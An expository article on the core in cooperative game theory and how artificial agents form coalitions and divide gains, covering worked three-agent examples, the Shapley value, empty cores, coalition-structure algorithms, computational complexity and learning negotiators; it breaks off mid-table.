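# The core in cooperative AI: how artificial agents form coalitions and divide the gains

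## What the core is and how to test a division of gains

The core is the set of ways to divide the gains from cooperation so that no group of players could do better by leaving and working on its own. The concept comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what self-interested players can gain by working together and how they might share it. Economists first used the core to study trade, and computer scientists later applied it to artificial agents, which are programs or robots that pursue their own goals or those of their owners. In *Cooperative games and multiagent systems*, Airiau (2013) lists task allocation, sensor networks and electronic marketplaces as areas where such agents benefit from working together. The core is also relevant to cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people.

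Agents that could gain by cooperating have to decide who works with whom and how to divide the gains. These decisions are hard to make separately, because a rational agent will refuse to join a group if another group would give it more.

### Coalitions and their values

Suppose that three software agents, A, B and C, can take on paid jobs. None of them earns anything alone. A and B together earn 80, A and C earn 60, B and C earn 40, and all three together earn 100:

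v(A) = v(B) = v(C) = 0
v(AB) = 80, v(AC) = 60, v(BC) = 40
v(ABC) = 100

A coalition is a group of agents that act together. A single agent also counts as a coalition, and the grand coalition, N, contains every agent. The value function v, which most of the literature calls the characteristic function, gives the total each coalition can earn by itself. It does not specify how the members share that total.

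The value function also simplifies by assuming that AB earns 80 whatever C does. In a real market, C might undercut A and B, and then 80 would be wrong. *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, mentions one solution, which is working out what the outsiders would do if they pursued their own interests and setting the coalition's value accordingly.

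The three agents need not all work together; A and B could form a coalition and leave C alone. A coalition structure splits the agents into coalitions that do not overlap. In this example the grand coalition earns the most, because the game is superadditive: two separate coalitions never lose by merging. AB and C earn 80 apart and 100 together. Not every game is superadditive. *Cooperative Games* (Strass, 2024) gives the example of two teams of programmers who use rival text editors. Each team can finish its half of a task in eight hours, but a merged team might not finish the whole task in that time.

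### Testing a division

A coalition blocks a division if it could leave and make all its members better off. When agents can pay one another, the test only requires comparing the total the coalition receives with the total it could earn on its own. If A and B receive 70 between them but could earn 80 as a pair, they can leave, each take as much as before, and share the extra 10.

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition blocks. The payments must add up to v(N), and every coalition S must receive at least v(S). Write x_A for the payment to A, and so on. A division in the example belongs to the core if it meets all of these conditions:

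x_A + x_B + x_C = 100
x_A + x_B ≥ 80
x_A + x_C ≥ 60
x_B + x_C ≥ 40
x_A, x_B and x_C ≥ 0

An equal split gives each agent 33.3, so every pair receives 66.7. That is enough for AC and BC, but A and B could earn 80 without C, so AB blocks the split. A division of 50 for A, 35 for B and 15 for C is in the core. AB receives 85 against a value of 80, AC receives 65 against 60, and BC receives 50 against 40. No agent gets less than zero, and the payments add up to 100.

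A quicker way to find the whole core is to work out the most each agent can receive. If AB must receive at least 80 out of 100, then C can receive at most 20. By the same reasoning, B can receive at most 40 and A at most 60. Each cap equals the amount by which the total would fall if that agent left. The caps also set minimums. A must receive at least 40, since B and C together can receive at most 60. B's payment lies between 20 and 40, and C's between 0 and 20. So (60, 40, 0) is also in the core, even though C receives nothing for adding 20 to what A and B can earn.

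The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea in 1881, for traders who could withdraw from a market and deal among themselves. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the mathematicians Donald Gillies and Lloyd Shapley were the first to treat the core as a separate concept, in work that began in 1953. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* also names both men, while Airiau credits only Gillies.

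### Stability and fairness

The core often contains many divisions. In 1953 Shapley proposed a rule that always produces exactly one division. If the agents join the coalition one at a time, the amount each adds on arrival depends on the order in which they join. Each agent therefore receives the average of what it adds over all possible orders, of which there are six for three agents.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
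|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |

The last row, the Shapley value, is not in the core. A and B together receive 76.7, less than the 80 they could get without C, so AB blocks it. Equivalently, C's share of 23.3 is above its cap of 20. The Shapley value averages C's contributions, including the 60 it adds to A alone and the 40 it adds to B alone. But C adds only 20 once A and B are together, so they have no reason to give it more.

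The case for the Shapley value is a case about fairness. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, sets out the four conditions from which Shapley derived it:

- The payments use up the whole of v(N).
- Two agents that contribute the same to every coalition receive the same.
- An agent that contributes nothing to any coalition receives nothing.
- If one adds two games together, each agent's payment in the combined game is the sum of its payments in the two.

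Only one rule, the Shapley value, satisfies all four conditions. The last condition mostly serves mathematical convenience, and Serrano concedes that it has the least to do with fairness. The Shapley value can be read as a recommendation about what agents ought to receive, and the core as a prediction about which agreements will hold when any group is free to leave. Some evidence from bargaining between people supports that prediction. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) cites behavioural studies in which the core could predict how people divided payments better than the Shapley value did.

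A stable division can look very unfair. Strass describes 100 shoemakers who have each made one left shoe and 101 who have each made one right shoe. A pair sells for $10. The core contains only one division, which gives $10 to each left-shoe maker and nothing to each right-shoe maker. Because there is one spare right shoe, if any right-shoe maker were paid, everybody else could drop that person, still sell 100 pairs and share the money.

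Both demands can be met in a convex game, where an agent's contribution never shrinks as the coalition it joins gets larger. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of a partnership between Mary, who is senior, and two juniors, Peter and Paul. Mary earns 50 alone and each junior earns 10. Mary and one junior earn 90, the juniors together earn 25, and all three earn 135. So Mary adds 50 on her own, 80 to one junior and 110 to both. Divisions in the core can give Mary anything from 50 to 110, and her Shapley value is 80, the midpoint. Shapley (1965) proved in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* that in every convex game the Shapley value lies at the centre of gravity of the core's corner points.

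The game between A, B and C is not convex, because A adds 80 to B but only 60 to B and C together. The Shapley value is therefore not guaranteed to be in the core, though it may be. If the grand coalition earned 105 instead of 100, the Shapley value would be (45, 35, 25) and no pair could block it, even though the game becomes convex only at 140.

An AI agent's contribution will probably often shrink as its coalition grows, because agents with similar skills can partly replace one another. The model in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) assumes that an agent adds less the more agents a coalition already has. The paper therefore does not use Shapley's guarantee, and it leaves open when its game has any stable outcome of this kind.

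### When no division is stable

If the grand coalition earns 85 instead of 100 and nothing else changes, the game is still superadditive, since 85 is more than the 80 that AB earns without C. The three agents still earn more together than they could in any other coalition structure.

AB must receive at least 80, AC at least 60 and BC at least 40, which adds up to 180. Each agent belongs to two of the three pairs, so this sum counts every agent's payment twice. The agents have only 85 to divide, and twice 85 is 170, so no division can satisfy all three pairs and the core is empty.

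The same addition works for any three agents. A stable division requires

v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2 v(N)

In a superadditive game this condition is also sufficient. Each agent's cap is v(N) minus the value of the other two as a pair, so the caps add up to 3 v(N) minus the sum of the pair values. If the pair values add up to no more than 2 v(N), the caps add up to at least v(N), and the agents can divide the whole total without anyone exceeding a cap. When the grand coalition earns 100, the caps are 60, 40 and 20, which add up to 120. When it earns 85, the caps are 45, 25 and 5, which add up to only 75, so dividing the full 85 would put at least one agent over its cap.

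The core shrinks as the grand coalition's earnings fall. At 90 it contains only the division (50, 30, 10), and below 90 it is empty.

When the core is empty, any agreement can be upset by some coalition. Serrano illustrates this with a parliament of 100 seats where 51 votes pass a bill and the winners share a prize of 1. One party has 35 seats and five small parties have 13 each. If the large party takes the whole prize, the five small ones can combine and take 0.2 each. The large party can then offer two of them a third each and keep a third for itself, and the bargaining can go on like this without end. The Shapley value still exists in this game (a third for the large party and 2/15 for each small one), but a coalition can upset that division too, so the parties have no reason to stop there.

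Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, independently found the exact condition for a non-empty core with larger numbers of agents. Suppose the agents divide their time among several coalitions instead of all working together. Each coalition runs for some fraction of the time, with all its members present, and every agent's fractions add up to one. The core is non-empty if and only if no such timetable earns more than the grand coalition. In the example, each pair could work for half the time, for a total of 40 + 30 + 20 = 90, which is less than 100 but more than 85.

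There are infinitely many timetables, but *On the Set of Balanced Games* (2025) explains that a finite list of them is enough for the test. The list grows quickly with the number of agents, which is partly why the core is hard to compute. *Cores of 3-distant convex games* (2026) replaces the list with one simple condition for games where an agent's contribution may fall when one more agent joins but not when two or more do. The example with A, B and C is a game of this kind.

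If the core is empty, the agents can still use the least core, the set of divisions that minimise the largest amount any coalition could gain by leaving. Call that minimum ε. Each pair may now fall short of its value by ε, so each agent's cap rises by ε. With a grand coalition that earns 85, the caps add up to 75 + 3ε and have to reach 85, so ε is 3.3. The only division in the least core is (48.3, 28.3, 8.3). It gives AB 76.7 instead of 80, AC 56.7 instead of 60, and BC 36.7 instead of 40, so each pair is 3.3 short. The Shapley value of this game, (38.3, 28.3, 18.3), would leave AB 13.3 short.

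One can read ε as a cost of leaving. Airiau notes that setting up a coalition takes effort and that a very small gain may not be worth it. If A and B would have to spend 5 on finding new jobs without C, they will not leave for a gain of 3.3. Instead of a penalty for leaving, somebody who wants the three agents to stay together could offer a subsidy. Adding 5 to their earnings brings the total to 90 and makes (50, 30, 10) stable.

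Strass describes a case where an outsider might well pay to keep a coalition together. Three hospitals need X-ray machines. A $5 million machine can serve any two of them, and a $9 million machine can serve all three. Buying the large machine together saves $6 million compared with three separate purchases, but any two hospitals can save $5 million by sharing the smaller one, so the core is empty. If two break away, the three hospitals spend $10 million instead of $9 million. A $1.5 million subsidy would keep them together, but that is more than the extra $1 million they would spend if two broke away, so a health authority that considered only this purchase would do better not to pay it.

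### Binding agreements and payments

All of this assumes that agreements are binding and utility is transferable. An agreement is binding if the parties cannot break it. Without a binding agreement, A could collect its 50 under the division (50, 35, 15) and then refuse to do its share of the work. Utility is transferable if a coalition can split its gain among its members in any proportion, as it can with money that they all value equally. These assumptions may or may not hold for AI agents.

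In a hedonic game, as researchers now use the term, there are no payments to bargain over, and each agent cares only about which coalition it belongs to. Greenberg and Dreze (1980), in *Hedonic Coalitions*, studied people who also care about what they consume. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) models groups of language-model agents as hedonic games. In that model, a coalition structure is core-stable if no group of agents could form a new coalition that every one of them strictly prefers to its current one.

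Suppose the grand coalition of A, B and C again earns 100, but every coalition must split its gains equally. A and B get 40 each as a pair and only 33.3 each in the grand coalition, so they form AB and shut C out. The total falls from 100 to 80. C would accept 15 and leave the rest to A and B, but the equal-split rule prevents it from making that offer.

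## Choosing which agents work together and computing their payments

Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, divide coalition formation into three activities: choosing a coalition structure, solving each coalition's problem, and dividing the value. They point out that these activities interact, because the coalition an agent wants to join depends on what it would receive there. Most algorithms nevertheless choose the structure first and compute the payments afterwards.

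Agents compute the value function by solving each coalition's own problem. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core*, give the example of delivery companies that could pool their trucks and deliveries. To calculate what a coalition would earn, the companies have to plan the best routes for the combined fleet, which can take a lot of computation. The algorithms below assume that the agents have already done this work or can look up any coalition's value when they need it.

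In a superadditive game the agents can simply form the grand coalition, but Sandholm and colleagues argue that many real games are not superadditive. A larger coalition may spend more on communication, face antitrust penalties, or take so long to solve its joint problem that its members would do better in smaller groups.

### Small coalitions and greedy choice

Shehory and Kraus (1998), in *Methods for task allocation via agent coalition formation*, studied agents that have a set of tasks and form a coalition for each one. The agents all want the best outcome for the group as a whole. In the simplest version, where an agent can join only one coalition, they proceed as follows:

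1. The agents cap the size of a coalition at some number k. A hundred agents could form about 10^30 coalitions, but only 166,750 of these have three members or fewer.
2. They share out the job of valuing these coalitions.
3. They form the coalition with the lowest cost per member, give it its task and set its members aside. They then update the remaining values and choose again.

If coalitions are limited to k agents, the number of possible coalitions among n agents grows roughly as n^k for fixed k. Without this limit, the number doubles with each additional agent.

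A greedy rule like this can miss the best structure, but there is a limit to how much worse it can do. The argument is simplest if a coalition's cost does not depend on its task and never rises when a member drops out. Suppose the best structure contains a coalition of three that costs 6. While all three agents are free, they could form that coalition at 2 each, so the greedy rule never pays more than 2 per member. Once one of them has gone elsewhere, the other two could still work together for at most 6, or 3 each. The last agent costs at most 6. The three therefore cost no more than 2 + 3 + 6 = 11 under the greedy rule, against 6 in the best structure. For a cap of k, the ratio is at most

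1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

which is 1.83 for k = 3 and 2.93 for k = 10.

Shehory and Kraus describe their bounds as low, while Sandholm and colleagues call them loose. Sandholm and colleagues also object, more seriously, that the bounds are relative only to the best structure the cap allows. If ten agents could earn a large sum together and nothing in smaller groups, a method with a cap of three would miss the whole sum, and the bound would still hold.

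Because these agents care only about the total, they have no payments to argue over. With the pair values from the three-agent example and a cap of two agents per coalition, they would form AB, which earns the most per member, and leave C alone. A self-interested C would try to lure A or B away. Shehory and Kraus's earlier paper, *Coalition formation among autonomous agents* (1993), deals with agents that join a coalition only if they gain by it. It presents two algorithms for superadditive games, each of which forms coalitions and distributes the payoff.

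### Searching with a guarantee

If coalitions can be any size, the number of coalition structures quickly becomes unmanageable as agents are added. Three agents can form 5 structures, ten can form 115,975, and fifteen can form about 1.4 billion. Sandholm and colleagues asked how many of these a program must examine before it can guarantee anything about the quality of the best one it has found.

*Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) arranges the coalition structures in a graph, with one level for each number of coalitions. In the four-agent graph, the grand coalition is at the bottom. The next level up has the seven ways to split the agents into two coalitions, the third has the six ways to split them into three, and the top has the structure where everyone works alone. A line joins two structures if merging two coalitions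 in one of them produces the other.

If no coalition has a negative value, searching the bottom two levels, meaning the grand coalition and all two-way splits, guarantees finding a structure worth at least 1/n of the best possible value. Every coalition appears on these levels, either as the grand coalition or as one side of a split. The best structure contains at most n coalitions, so the most valuable of them is worth at least 1/n of the total. That coalition appears in one of the searched structures, which is worth at least as much as the coalition itself.

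The two levels contain 2^(n−1) structures, or 512 for ten agents, which is 0.44% of the total. No smaller search guarantees anything, because agent A belongs to 512 of the coalitions that ten agents can form, and each structure contains only one of them. A program that examines 511 structures therefore misses at least one of these coalitions, which could be worth a thousand times as much as everything else. Sandholm and colleagues also prove that no other set of 512 structures gives a guarantee.

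If time remains, their algorithm jumps to the top of the graph and works downwards. For ten agents, their formula gives these guarantees:

| Structures examined | Guaranteed share of the best value |
|---|---|
| 511 or fewer | none |
| 512 | 1/10 |
| 513 | 1/5 |
| 1,308 | 1/3 |
| 30,015 | 1/2 |
| 115,975 | all |

Checking one more structure, the one where every agent works alone, doubles the guaranteed share. Further searching raises it more and more slowly. A program that searches only by starting with separate agents and merging them can guarantee nothing until it reaches the grand coalition, which it checks last.

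These guarantees describe the worst case, and the search will often find a much better structure. But the minimum search grows quickly, covering 537 million structures for 30 agents. The result does not apply to Shehory and Kraus's task allocation, where the values have more structure that an algorithm may be able to exploit.

A program that can look up the value of each coalition separately can find the best structure faster by using dynamic programming. It starts with the smallest coalitions and checks whether the members of each would earn more by splitting in two, reusing its earlier results for the parts. This takes at most about 3^n steps for n agents, because each agent can be in one part, in the other part or outside the coalition. For 20 agents, that is about 3.5 billion steps, compared with 52 trillion structures. The drawback is that the program produces no answer until it finishes.

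### From thirty agents to thousands

Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) report in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* that the fastest exact algorithms now combine dynamic programming with searches that can stop early. They put the limit for exact algorithms at around 30 agents. They do not expect anyone to find an algorithm that always solves problems with hundreds of agents, because no one has proved that a program can find the best structure without going through all the coalition values.

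Their own algorithm, SALDAE, lacks this guarantee but can handle thousands of agents. It moves through the same graph of structures by splitting and merging coalitions, always continuing from the most valuable structure it has just generated. When it finds a new best structure, it also explores the structures on the path between the old best and the new one, in case one of them is better. It runs several searches at once, with rules to stop them from examining the same structures. Taguelmimt and colleagues tested SALDAE on nine standard ways of generating coalition values, including benchmarks for disaster response and for allocating electric vehicles, and report that it compared favourably with the best existing methods.

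*Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) assumes that coalition values follow a simple random model. Under that assumption, statistical methods for picking out a few important components very probably find a structure close to the best one in polynomial time. Dynamic programming typically needs exponential time to do as well. This does not contradict Sandholm and colleagues, because their proof allows an unseen coalition to have any value, while the random model makes such extreme values unlikely. The result's usefulness depends on whether real coalition values resemble the model, and values that depend on a few rare combinations of skills may not.

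### Sharing out the valuations

Ten agents can form 1,023 coalitions. If each agent valued every coalition it belongs to, they would carry out 5,120 valuations, most of them duplicates. Shehory and Kraus had their agents negotiate over which of them would value each coalition. Payne and Riley (2026), in *From Necklaces to Coalitions*, repeat several criticisms of that scheme: the agents may have to exchange a very large number of messages, two agents may still value the same coalition, and some agents may do much more work than others.

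In Payne and Riley's method, each agent works out its share of the coalitions to value from its own number and the total number of agents, without sending any messages. A coalition can be drawn as a circle of beads, one for each agent, with black beads for members and white beads for non-members. Turning the circle produces other coalitions with the same pattern, and each agent values the one that starts from its own position. With three agents, A values A and AB, B values B and BC, and C values C and CA. The grand coalition looks the same from every position, so a further rule assigns it to one agent. No two agents value the same coalition, and under one version of the rule, the number of valuations differs by at most one between any two agents.

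Payne and Riley compared this method with one that Rahwan and Jennings published in 2007, in tests with up to 25 agents. The older method was about two to six times as fast at sharing out the coalitions, but the difference became negligible once they included the time needed to value a coalition. The new method used about a third as much memory.

An agent also assigns values only to coalitions that it belongs to. Payne and Riley argue that it then has a stake in getting the values right, whereas an outsider might misreport them to steer the result. That seems too optimistic where the values determine payments, because an agent may gain by overstating the value of its own coalitions. Suppose the grand coalition earns 100 and AB could earn 80, but A reports 95. The most that C can receive in the core then falls from 20 to 5, which leaves more for A and B to share.

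When agents share the search through the coalition structures, Sandholm and colleagues rely on checks instead. One randomly chosen agent can repeat another's search, and if it finds a better structure than the other reported, it collects a penalty from that agent. Agents will not search honestly if nobody ever checks, and a checker gains nothing if everybody is honest, so agents search honestly with some probability and check with some probability. A high enough penalty can make an honest search almost certain even when checks are rare. The scheme works because the checker can repeat the search. If only A and B know what they could earn together, C cannot check A's report.

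### When the best structure has no stable payments

Now suppose that all three agents together earn only 70, while AB still earns 80, AC 60 and BC 40. The best structure is AB with C alone, worth 80. Payments are in the core of a coalition structure if each coalition in the structure divides exactly what it earns among its members and no group of agents could earn more than it receives. In this structure, A and B must share 80 and C must receive nothing. A and C could therefore do better together unless A receives at least 60, and B and C could do better together unless B receives at least 40. These minimums add up to 100, but A and B have only 80 to share, so the core is empty.

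If A takes 50 and B takes 30, C can offer A 55 and keep 5. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer C 10 and keep 30. A then has nothing, so it can offer B 35 and keep 45. The structure would become stable only if AB earned at least 100, enough to pay A 60 and B 40.

Only a best coalition structure, one with the highest total value, can support stable payments. Under stable payments, the members of each coalition in the best structure together receive at least that coalition's value, so the payments add up to at least the value of the whole structure. A worse structure does not produce enough to cover them. Agents that want stability therefore have to find a best structure, but even then stable payments may not exist.

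### How hard it is to tell whether the core is empty

Conitzer and Sandholm value the grand coalition at whatever its members could earn in separate groups. In the example, this raises its value from 70 to 80, which is still below the 90 that a stable division needs.

One way to describe a game is to list only the coalitions that earn more than their members could in smaller groups. If two delivery companies work in different cities and would gain nothing by merging, for example, the list omits their merger. The list makes a proposed division easy to check, because only the listed coalitions matter. If an unlisted coalition receives less than it could earn on its own, so does at least one of the listed groups that make it up.

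Deciding whether any stable division exists is much harder. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their proof builds a game like this one. On their own, the 30 agents in a group G can earn money only in certain teams of three, and each of these teams earns 3. Two more agents, X and Y, earn 60 as a pair, and either of them also earns 60 with all of G.

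If ten of the teams cover G without overlapping, G earns 30 and everyone together earns 90. Paying 1 to each member of G and 30 each to X and Y is then stable. If no ten teams do this, the total is less than 90. For a division to be stable, G with X, G with Y, and X with Y must each receive at least 60. These amounts add up to at least 180 and count every agent twice, so a stable division needs at least 90 in total, and the core is empty. A fast test that always determined whether the core is empty could therefore also be used to determine quickly whether ten teams can cover G without overlapping, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

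The hard part is finding how much all the agents can earn in total, which again means searching for the best coalition structure. Given that number, the problem becomes a linear program, a set of conditions on sums of payments that standard methods can solve in time polynomial in the length of the list. The one exception is when agents can transfer utility only if they all work together. The problem then stays NP-complete even when the list of what the grand coalition can achieve is complete.

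Sometimes there is no short list of coalitions to check. In a graph game, each pair of agents has a weight, and a coalition earns the sum of the weights between its members. Computing the grand coalition's value takes only addition. But *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) explains that Deng and Papadimitriou showed that deciding whether the core is non-empty is co-NP-complete. Any of the 2^n − 1 coalitions might block a division, and they cannot all be checked quickly. The difficulty comes from negative weights, which represent agents that get in each other's way. If no weights are negative, splitting each weight equally between its two agents is always stable.

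### Approximating stable payments

Sandholm and colleagues describe a transfer scheme that searches for stable payments by correcting an unstable division step by step. When a coalition receives less than its value, the scheme gives its members equal shares of the shortfall, then takes an equal amount from every agent to restore the total.

Suppose A, B and C earn 100 together and start from an equal split. A and B together receive 13.3 less than the 80 they could earn without C, so the scheme raises each of their payments by 6.7. All three then give up 4.4 each to bring the total back to 100, which leaves A and B with 35.6 each and C with 28.9. A and B are now 8.9 short, and each further round removes a third of the remaining shortfall. The payments approach (40, 40, 20), which is in the core. If the core is not empty, the scheme always converges to a division in it.

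With 100 agents, no program could go through all 10^30 coalitions. An earlier method by Yan and Procaccia draws a random sample of coalitions and solves a linear program for only those. Gemp and colleagues avoid the linear program by drawing a new batch of coalitions at each step and adjusting the payments much as the transfer scheme does. Since the core may be empty, they aim for the least core and adjust ε, the shortfall they allow each coalition, along with the payments. The algorithm pushes ε down but penalises any shortfall greater than ε, and it increases the penalty while such shortfalls persist.

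They compared the two methods on 2,500 random voting games with 100 agents. Each agent had 1 to 100 votes, and a coalition earned 1 if its votes reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. On average, the new method found payments with a clearly smaller worst shortfall in the same computing time. The linear program sometimes did better when the threshold was close to half of the expected total vote.

Gemp and colleagues could not compute the true worst shortfall in games of this size, so they estimated it from 50,000 sampled coalitions. This is a fair way to compare two methods, but it does not show that the payments are stable, because a coalition outside the sample might gain much more by leaving. Self-interested agents would have good reason to look for such a coalition.

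The method is also fast enough to study which games are stable. In voting games with 15 agents, a very high threshold made blocking less likely, because often only the grand coalition could reach it. Graph games with 32 agents were less stable when the weights varied widely and when each pair had roughly an even chance of being connected. In the largest game, the 1,000 players were pieces of data for rating language models rather than agents, and the Shapley value identified the most important data better than the least core did.

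A transfer scheme doesn't ensure that following it is rational for an agent. Sandholm and colleagues note that an agent might get a better result for itself by deviating from the scheme. Economists who study coalitional bargaining therefore ask what happens when every agent uses its own best strategy. In Okada's model of superadditive games, a randomly chosen agent proposes a coalition and a division, and the coalition forms if all its members accept. Patient agents form the grand coalition and split its value equally only if no other coalition earns more per member. That condition fails when A, B and C earn 100 together, because AB earns more per member.

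In Evans's model, agents spend resources to compete for the right to make the next proposal. If agents lose nothing from delay and the core is not empty, the payoffs in equilibria where agents use fixed strategies are exactly those in the core. If agents do lose from delay, no such equilibrium exists.

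## Agents that learn to form coalitions

Agents can learn from experience what coalitions would earn and how to negotiate. The algorithms for choosing coalitions assume that agents can look up what any coalition would earn. Often they can't, because the earnings depend on their partners' abilities, which they may not know. Asking the partners may not help. *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) points out that agents usually have an incentive to exaggerate their abilities. Even agents that know every coalition's value still need a strategy for deciding whom to approach, how much to offer and when to refuse.

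### Learning what partners can do

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier study agents that form coalitions repeatedly and revise their beliefs about their partners after each job. In their example, a skilled carpenter has to choose between two electricians, D and E. A successful housing project pays 1,000 if it is ambitious and 500 if it is moderate, and a failed project pays nothing.

| Electrician's ability | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds | Carpenter's belief about D | Carpenter's belief about E |
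|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 90% | 30% | 50% |
| Medium | 40% | 80% | 40% | 30% |
| Bad | 10% | 70% | 30% | 20% |

An ambitious project with E is worth 1,000 × (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 540 on average, and a moderate one is worth 415. With D, an ambitious project is worth 430 and a moderate one 400, so the carpenter should try the ambitious project with E.

If the ambitious project with E fails, the chance that E is good drops from 50% to 22% by Bayes' rule. The best project with E is then a moderate one worth 391, and the carpenter should switch to D. If the ambitious project succeeds, another ambitious one with E is worth 685.

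An agent can benefit from trying an unfamiliar partner who looks slightly worse than a known one, because a partner who turns out to be good will be useful on every later job. Finding the best balance between trying new partners and keeping known ones takes too much computation, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier developed approximations. They found that agents could earn high rewards even if they never settled into stable coalitions.

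These agents need a different version of the core, because they may disagree about what a coalition is worth. Their agreements specify which project to attempt and what fraction of the uncertain payoff each member gets. An agreement is in the weak Bayesian core if no other coalition exists whose members all believe they would be strictly better off in it. The strong Bayesian core also rules out any agreement where a single agent believes that it would gain by joining some coalition and that no other member of that coalition would lose.

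An agreement can therefore be stable because the agents underestimate one another. If the carpenter and E each wrongly thought the other incompetent, they would not leave their current partners to work together, but they might once they learned more.

The Bayesian core, like the ordinary core, can be empty. In *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007) proved that if a game and every smaller game within it have non-empty Bayesian cores, some equilibrium of the corresponding bargaining game produces an agreement in the full game's Bayesian core. In *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, Ieong and Shoham define the core under uncertainty in three other ways, depending on whether agents judge an agreement before they have any private information, after each has received its own, or after everything is known.

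When agents do know the values, trial and error can lead them to the core. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier describe a process by Dieckmann and Schwalbe in which agents sometimes get a chance to switch coalitions and demand as much as the new partners can give. They also occasionally try a move that does not look best. If the core is not empty, the process reaches it with probability 1. One drawback, according to *Distributed Learning Dynamics for Coalitional Games* (2023), is that an agent must know the whole coalition structure and every other agent's demand to calculate its best move.

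### Learning to negotiate

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) trained their agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat actions that have earned it reward. They did not give the agents a bargaining rule.

Each game had five agents with weights drawn from a bell curve around 6. A team won if its weights added up to at least 15, the quota. The first winning team to reach an agreement shared a fixed reward, and everyone else got nothing. Bachrach and colleagues call each set of weights and quota a board, and write one of them as [5, 6, 7, 8, 9; 15]. They used two sets of negotiating rules:

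- In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposes a winning team and a division of the reward. If every member accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, either a new round begins with another random proposer or the game ends with nothing for anybody, according to a fixed probability.
- In Team Patches, the agents move around a 15-by-15 grid with coloured patches and set the share they demand. A team forms when the agents on one patch have enough weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward. After 100 steps without agreement, everyone gets nothing.

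Bachrach and colleagues trained the agents for 500,000 games on 150 boards and tested them on 50 new ones. In Propose-Accept, they compared groups of five learners with groups in which a hand-written program, or bot, replaced one learner. A bot that aimed to divide the reward in proportion to the agents' weights received an average share of 0.178, and one that used their Shapley values received 0.185. The reported average for learners in the all-learner groups was 0.203. That figure must be slightly too high, since five agents sharing one reward cannot average more than 0.200, so the learners' advantage is probably a little smaller than reported.

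The bots were also weak opponents. They picked a winning team at random, even if it included members they did not need, and half the time they turned down an offer that exactly matched their own target. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that a well-designed bot might beat the learners. The advantage of learning is that nobody has to write a new bot when the negotiating rules change.

They then compared the learners' average rewards with the Shapley value on 20 boards. Under both sets of rules, most results were close to it, though the paper shows this in plots and gives no correlation coefficient. The match was worse on boards where some agents were much stronger than others. The strong agents still earned more there, but by less than the Shapley value predicts. Telling the agents everyone's Shapley value did not change this pattern, so it did not arise simply because they failed to work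 out how strong their positions were.

Each learner's objective was to maximise its own reward, not to divide rewards fairly. The rules of Propose-Accept may explain much of the match with the Shapley values. Bachrach and colleagues solved a simplified version, with a known number of rounds, by working backwards from the last round. In a game with two agents of weight 0.4, three of weight 0.2 and a quota of 1, self-interested play over ten rounds gives each heavy agent 0.315 of the reward and each light one 0.124, compared with Shapley values of 0.300 and 0.133.

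Details that the value function leaves out also affected the result. In Team Patches, the heaviest agent's share fell significantly when it started further from the patches, because the others had time to form a team before it arrived.

It is unclear how far these results extend to games where different coalitions earn different amounts. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) studies bargaining with random proposers, much as in Propose-Accept. Earlier work had proved that when every successful coalition divides the same prize, each agent's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium with fixed strategies. Evdokimov shows that expected payoffs can differ between equilibria when the prize depends on the coalition, even with three agents. In such a game, two groups of learners could train under the same rules and settle on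 different divisions.

Agents did match the theory in one test with varying prizes. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) trained three agents to bargain over the gains from sharing deliveries. The agents came within 3.9% of optimal play on average and learned to split the gains equally, as Okada's bargaining model predicts for that setting.

In Propose-Accept and Team Patches, the game enforces any deal. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of work at DeepMind, describes simple models of economic competition in which agents learning independently failed to find beneficial alliances until they could make contracts with one another.

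### Why the core could not be the yardstick

Bachrach and colleagues could not have used the core for their comparison, because it is empty on almost all their boards. A voting game has a non-empty core only if some agent belongs to every winning team and can therefore veto any deal.

To see why, suppose a team can win without a particular agent. All the other agents together can then win too, since adding members never makes a winning team lose. They could claim the whole reward for themselves, so a stable division must give this agent nothing. If no agent has a veto, this is true of every agent, so no division of the reward is stable. If some agent does have a veto, giving it the whole reward is stable, because no team can win without it.

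On the board [5, 6, 7, 8, 9; 15], the agents with weights 6 and 9 can win together, and so can those with weights 7 and 8. No agent is in both teams, so the core is empty. The core is also empty on most other boards, since any four agents with weights around 6 have a combined weight of about 24, far above the quota.

The least core always exists and could have served as a second yardstick. On this board it contains a single division, which differs a good deal from the Shapley value:

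| Agent's weight | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
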